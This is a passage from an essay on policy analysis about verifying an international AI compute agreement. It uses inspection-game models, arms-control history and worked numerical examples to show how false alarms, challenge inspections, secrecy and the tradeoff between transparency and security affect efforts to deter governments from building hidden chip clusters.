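False accusations hardly matter when the penalty is light, but they remove most of the advantage of a heavy penalty, because compliant governments fear it too. As the penalty L grows, the detection probability needed for deterrence falls toward the false-accusation rate q but never reaches it. If the other parties punish innocent governments as often as guilty ones, a government is better off cheating however severe the punishment, since it faces the same risk either way and might gain something by cheating. Becker's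 idea of combining rare detection with very heavy penalties therefore works only where false convictions are even rarer than detection.

In the formula, a government loses as much from a mistaken accusation as from a deserved one. Avenhaus assumes that it loses less from a mistaken one, which is reasonable if it can clear its name. If an innocent government loses 90 instead of 900, a 5% chance of accusation raises the threshold only from 10% to 10.45%.

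The probability q applies to a whole government, so it differs from the false positive rate for one site. Suppose all 1,000 candidates are in one country, and the other parties punish it whenever any site fails both checks. Each innocent site has a 0.1% chance of failing both, so even a complying country has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken accusation. If punishment means a loss of 900, a complying country loses 569 on average. Cheating would leave it even worse off, so the threat still deters, but the government would have good reason not to sign the agreement.

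A third check as accurate as the second would cut the chance of a mistaken accusation to 2% and the average loss from complying to about 18. It would also lower the chance of catching a real cluster from 81% to 73%. For a government with these stakes, the third check is well worth adding, because a detection probability of only about 12% would then be enough to deter it. But if monitors search once a year and their errors are independent from year to year, a 2% yearly risk of a mistaken accusation becomes an 18% risk over ten years.

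False alarms could also make an agreement too expensive to sustain. Gan's model of a pause leaves them out, but his numbers can be used for a rough calculation. If a false alarm restarts the race, each country loses 1.5, the same as a caught cheater. A 5% chance of a false alarm during the 12-month response window raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 32% to 35%. A 20% chance raises it to 45%, which requires about 0.051 findings a month. But false alarms also make cooperation less valuable, so the countries would pay for at most 0.044, and the agreement fails. It can survive a false-alarm chance of up to about 16%.

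### Whether false alarms matter in inspection games

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) study this question for nuclear facilities in the European Union in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, and their answer is reassuring. In their model, inspectors visit one facility twice a year without warning, and a full inventory check at the end of the year reveals any violation. The operator can start a violation at the beginning of the year or just after a visit, and gains more the longer it lasts. Each visit may miss a violation or raise a false alarm. A false alarm harms both sides, but the inspectors clear it up and the year continues.

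Suppose each visit has a 50% chance of catching a violation. Without false alarms, the operator complies if the sanction is at least half of what it would gain from a violation that lasted all year. If false alarms cost an innocent operator an average of 10% of that gain at each visit, the sanction must be at least 62.5% of the gain, by the paper's formula. The best times for the visits also become earlier, shifting from three and six months into the year to about two months and four and a half months.

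A cost of 10% is very high, however. If the false alarm rate is 5% and each alarm costs the operator a tenth of the year's gain, the average cost is 0.5% and the required sanction rises only from 50% to 50.6%. Avenhaus and Krieger expect the real cost to be very small and conclude that planners may ignore false alarms when scheduling inspections, although clearing them up can cause technical and organisational problems.

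Their result probably applies to declared data centers, where inspectors would make a few visits to a known address and could settle most doubts on the spot. It is a poor guide to the search for hidden clusters. At a 5% false alarm rate, two visits a year to one plant produce about one false alarm every ten years, while a single screening of 1,000 sites produces about 50. The model also assumes that inspectors know which building to check and that the stocktaking settles every doubt within the year.

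*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from search problems. When a destroyer hunts a submarine, for example, the submarine's commander breaks no rule by hiding. Finding a hidden cluster involves both problems, because the owner is breaking a rule and the inspectors do not know where to look.

### Visiting a suspicious site

A visit is the most convincing third check, because a person inside the building can see whether it contains AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. It lists these inspections as a way to check monitored chips rather than to find hidden ones, although a short-notice visit could do either.

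False alarms can use up a limited number of inspection visits. Suppose an AI agreement allowed seven visits a year, the number the United States wanted for a nuclear test ban in 1963. If inspectors chose at random among the 51 or so sites flagged by the first check, they would have about a 12% chance of visiting the hidden cluster. If they visited only sites that had also failed the second check, they could nearly always visit all of them, and their chance would rise to 81%. A cheater could try to lower the inspectors' chances by building decoys. If it built 50 cheap warehouses with oversized cooling plants, inspectors using only the first check would have about a 6% chance instead of 12%.

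The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-known rules for such visits. A member may not refuse a challenge inspection on its territory, but receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. If a request turns out to be abusive, the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

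Under the convention's "managed access" rules, the host may protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers and limiting inspectors to a sample of buildings that the inspectors choose. It may also wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

These rules would suit some AI agreements better than others. If an agreement restricted only what people do with their chips, a host that could log off its computers could hide the evidence. Under the MIRI draft, which bans larger undeclared clusters, inspectors would only need to see the hardware. The host would struggle to remove 300 racks of servers in 108 hours, especially since the convention requires it to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival. But it could remove a cluster of 100 chips in a shipping container before the recording started.

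The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention, but neither it nor any other member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may hold back for several reasons. A request shows the suspect what the accuser knows, and perhaps how it found out. A violator may be able to clean up before inspectors arrive. A visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps the suspect, even if the inspectors went to the wrong building. In the example with 1,000 candidates, more than half of the sites that failed both checks would be innocent, so a government that feared embarrassment might never request an inspection.

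One remedy is to make inspections routine. Under New START, each side could inspect the other without accusing it of anything. An AI agreement could likewise give each party a yearly quota of visits to undeclared sites, so that finding no hidden cluster would be an ordinary result. Wasil and colleagues still expect governments to find inspections intrusive, and to weigh that against how much they distrust each other and how worried they are about AI.

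Inspections can also expose commercial secrets. A foreign inspector who walks through an innocent data center may learn who its customers are, what equipment it uses and how its owner protects it. A party might even flag a building in order to spy on it. Using inspectors from an international body, who report only whether undeclared chips were present, would reduce this risk.

A government that complies can also help clear its own sites. It could register its cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other large users of electricity, and let inspectors visit each one before any suspicion arises. If this removed 900 of the 1,000 candidates, the first check would flag about five innocent sites instead of 50. After the second check, a site still flagged would be a hidden cluster 89% of the time instead of 45%. Inspectors would have to revisit some registered sites at random, because an owner could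 move AI chips into a mine after its first inspection.

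## The risk that remains and the monitoring states would accept

Registering smelters and cryptocurrency mines would make a search for hidden clusters more accurate, but the parties would still have to decide how accurate it needs to be, which depends on whether they want deterrence, assurance or prevention. Deterrence means persuading a government that weighs gains against losses not to cheat. Assurance means giving the other parties good reason to believe that nobody is cheating. Prevention means stopping a violation that somebody attempts anyway. The deterrence threshold applies only to the first goal. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter, even though 68% of attempts would still succeed.

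### Deterrence, assurance and prevention

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. If monitors can detect 32% of such clusters and find nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to 23%. For the estimate to fall to 5%, the monitors would have to be able to detect about 88% of such clusters.

Prevention also depends on how many parties might cheat. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 5% chance of trying at some point during the agreement. With a 32% chance of detection, each has a 3.4% chance of trying and succeeding (5% × 68%), so the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 29% (1 − 0.966¹⁰). With a 90% chance of detection, it is 5%.

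| Chance of detection | Suspicion that remains if monitors find nothing | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 23% | 29% |
| 60% | 15% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.8% | 1% |

The detection probability in every row is high enough to deter a government with the stakes in Gan's example. The table uses one probability for both columns, although a discovery made too late to stop a project can still show the other parties that somebody cheated.

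The 5% figure is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Halving it would cut the risk at 32% detection from 29% to 16%, the same reduction as raising detection to 66%. If each party had a 5% chance of trying each year, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be 97% with 32% detection and 39% with 90% detection.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but a war scare could tempt several governments at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which five of the ten parties would try, and nobody would try otherwise. Each party's average chance of trying is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success at 32% detection falls from 29% to 10%. In that crisis, however, at least one party would almost certainly succeed, and on average three or four would.

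If the United States and China were the only parties of concern, an agreement would face a 7% risk at a 32% chance of detection. Other parties could also pose a risk. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post asks how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel that bought unused chips and hired defecting researchers. The author replies that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction, and that few people have the necessary skills, but concedes that the problem is not trivial. A cartel outside the agreement has no treaty benefits to lose, so deterring it would take other penalties.

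### Why a government might cheat anyway

If detection is above the threshold, a government that calculates correctly never tries. The formula assumes, however, that complying is worth 0. Let c be how much worse than 0 a government expects complying to turn out. It then complies only if:

p ≥ (G + c) / (G + L)

This is the formula for false accusations with c in place of qL. Suppose again that G is 100 and L is 900. Suppose also that the government would lose 1,000 from a rival's secret project if it had kept the agreement, but nothing if it had its own cluster.

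| What the government believes | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival is complying | 0 | 10% |
| There is a 22% chance that its rival is cheating | 220 | 32% |
| Keeping the agreement would leave it 800 worse off | 800 | 90% |

With these numbers, each extra percentage point of suspicion raises the detection probability needed to deter the government by one point, so deterrence depends partly on reassuring it. Monitoring that catches 32% of violations would deter this government only while its suspicion stayed below 22%. If its suspicion started at 30%, a search that found nothing would lower it to 23%, which is still slightly too high.

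A government might expect to lose by complying if it thinks the agreement will collapse while its rival is ahead. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's authors argues that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. Fear of falling behind may lead it to sign, but would also tempt it to cheat if it stopped believing the deal would last.

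Leaders can also underestimate p, and better monitoring does not deter a government that fails to notice the improvement.

Plan A puts the chance that a covert Chinese project stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win at under 10% in its scenario, and concludes that the project would not be worth trying. That conclusion doesn't follow from the probability alone. If winning were worth 10,000 and every other outcome lost 900, a 10% chance of winning would make the attempt worth 190 on average. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain even if its covert project failed. But the agreement would slow America whether or not China cheated. That gives China a reason to sign, and China would lose this benefit if the discovery of its cheating ended the deal.

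### Secret methods

Intelligence agencies keep their methods secret, so a government that considers cheating has to guess its chance of being caught. Secrecy also protects the methods, since a known method is easier to evade. Suppose satellites and chip records each have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, a network of informants has a 30% chance, and the three are independent. Together they would have a 43% chance of exposing it. If the cheating government learned about the informants and silenced most of them, so that the network's chance fell to 5%, the combined chance would drop to 23%.

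But a rival that doesn't know about the informants will expect only a 19% risk of detection. If its threshold is 30%, it will build the cluster, although it would have complied had it known the true risk was 43%. Revealing the informants would not deter it either, because that would reduce the risk to 23%, which is also below the threshold. Monitors could instead publicise methods that still work once disclosed, such as checking sales records held abroad, to deter cheating, and keep fragile methods secret to catch whoever cheats anyway.

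Uncertainty alone might deter some governments. A risk-neutral government that thinks its risk of detection is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40% will act as if it were 20%, while a cautious one may plan for 40% and an overconfident one for almost nothing. The six covert weapons programmes are weak evidence on whether caution or overconfidence is more common. Other countries discovered them, so the governments behind them may have underestimated the risk, but a government that assumed a high risk and held back would have left no programme to discover.

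Daley proposes a compromise in which a panel that both sides trust would test monitoring methods and publish its conclusions and ranges of uncertainty, but not the methods. A government would then know roughly how likely it was to be caught without learning how to avoid it. Daley admits that the compromise would fail if the parties did not trust the panel. It would also be hard to apply to the search for hidden clusters, because intelligence agencies would have to show the panel their sources.

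### Coe and Vaynman's limit on monitoring

Governments could raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors see more. In Gan's model, the limit is how much each country would pay for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the more important limit is what monitoring reveals. They treat the cost of inspectors as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. In support of this, Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first monitoring hardware for declared data centers would cost less than ten billion dollars. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that its model leaves out the security risks of transparency, so an agreement could pass Gan's test and still fail because inspections exposed too much.

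In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state can offer a settlement or take a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms, at a cost k. The investment succeeds in that round with probability λ, and both states see a success immediately. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the investment with probability τ, which is higher if the first state has opened up.

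A deal saves the two states the cost of an arms race or war. Let S be that saving, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance, and let T be how much better off the first state would be once armed than if the deal simply ended. If the rounds are short enough to ignore discounting, the first state complies when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k

The left side is the reward it would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that its investment is detected. The right side is what it expects to gain from investing. The next table uses invented values of 100 for S, 500 for T and 5 for k.

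| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a round (λ) | Detection needed in a round (τ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 15% | 65% |
| 20% | 94% |

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because inspectors also learn information that would help in a war, and a state that learns enough may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose that in the example, any access that would raise the chance of detection above 50% would also reveal that much. A deal is then possible if secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each round, but not if the chance is 15%. Faster covert research could therefore make an AI agreement impossible even if inspectors cost nothing.

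In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except violations, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The first state could open itself up until detection was almost certain, and neither side would be weaker than without a deal. This result assumes access to any place at any time. A search for a few hundred chips would need access to ordinary warehouses and offices all over a country.

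### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. In their account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organization. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security service had the job of both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

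This case also shows that an innocent government may refuse inspections for reasons its accusers do not understand, which can undermine assurance. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and the war would not have happened. That is hard to test because it assumes the results would have satisfied Washington.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military production, which only inspectors could have checked. British officials opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how low the country's stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing this would have given France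 reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is the most encouraging case. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations and accepted that risk.

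The cases fit the theory well, but the selection is small and favours rivalries in which secrecy mattered. The missile treaty also shows that the amount of monitoring a state will accept can change. Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), an introduction to Vaynman's later book, uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

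### What inspectors would learn about AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley applies their work to data centers, where the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Monitors who checked whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Even summary reports might reveal a laboratory's schedule if analysts combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A government also has to worry about what a rival could infer from stored data using the AI systems available ten years later.

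Daley therefore wants monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Engineers might achieve this at declared sites, though nobody has shown that it works against a hostile state. Searches for hidden clusters are harder to limit in this way because inspectors have to enter innocent buildings.

Military bases are the hardest places to monitor. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They consider this sensible, since Iran would have rejected a deal that exposed its bases. If an AI agreement had the same exemption, a cheater would know to put its chips on military bases, and deterrence would depend on how well satellites and informants watched them.

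The trade-off should worsen as inspectors look for smaller clusters. Coe and Vaynman reason that a capability needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian equipment. A cluster of 100 chips is all three, and finding one in a warehouse might require the kind of access that Washington could not accept for missiles.

### How much hidden compute to tolerate

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the agreement to reach very small clusters because they think even one successful covert project would probably kill everyone. They hope inspectors would miss too few chips to matter. To enforce the restrictions on research, inspectors would check that training runs above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips used only approved techniques, so a covert project could not test new ones in those runs. One author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers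 stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate, and that monitors could watch that many people. The staff admit they have no precise definition of forbidden research and no settled way to verify a ban on it.

They expect the fear behind "verification at gunpoint" to lead governments to accept invasive inspections despite the trade-off between transparency and security, and to spend billions on better ones. This is plausible if a government thinks any superintelligence would destroy it too, but less plausible if it thinks the danger begins somewhat above the agreed limit, because it could then still hope to gain by secretly going a little further than its rival.

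Plan A accepts more hidden compute because it expects a covert project to be slow. If each of the ten possible violators had a 10% chance of success once it tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 5%, the same as with 90% detection. Slow research would thus substitute for better monitoring. Plan A's estimate of a covert project's speed is for China, and most of the ten would have fewer chips and researchers. Alexander adds that stopping improvements in chips and algorithms altogether could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Plan A also makes a comparison with an unrestrained race, next to which a small risk of successful cheating looks acceptable.

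Coe and Vaynman argue that holding a country with nuclear expertise to zero weapons takes closer monitoring than holding it to 100, because a few secret weapons matter more when nobody else has any. By the same logic, a near-total halt needs a higher chance of detection than an agreement under which legal projects keep advancing. So the institute's demand for tight coverage and Plan A's tolerance of gaps may each suit the agreement its supporters have in mind.

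Critics of Plan A doubt that discoveries would lead to action. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a risky breakthrough in 2031, regulators disagree about it, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree to a ban. The essay also argues that a government would hesitate to put its data centers within easy reach of a rival that might destroy them for reasons unrelated to AI, as China might if its economy depended less on chips than America's. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement would rule out a deal that made such an attack attractive, whereas Plan A deliberately creates the vulnerability to discourage both sides from defecting. One of the plan's authors replied that governments would have to handle disputes case by case, that this would still be better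 than the status quo, and that the team would welcome a better procedure.

An essay on Algorism, a website that promotes its own code of conduct, written with the help of AI, points out that somebody has to decide whether missing chips are an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project. Plan A's list of possible failures includes officials who explain warnings away. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If monitors confirmed 90% of violations but governments acted on only 30% of those, the effective detection probability would be 27%. In the example with ten possible violators, the chance of at least one success would be 31%, slightly higher than if monitors detected 32% of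 violations and governments always acted.

The three positions therefore differ on facts as well as values. Critics and the institute's staff differ most over whether leaders would be frightened enough to act on evidence. The institute's staff and Plan A differ over whether the agreement should stop legal research, and so over how many chips a covert project needs to become dangerous. If that number fell far enough, monitoring would no longer matter. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its plan, one participant asks what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that each could run superintelligent systems without the other noticing. Each would have to refuse to use it while knowing that the other might use it, which the participant thinks would take a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the agreement did.
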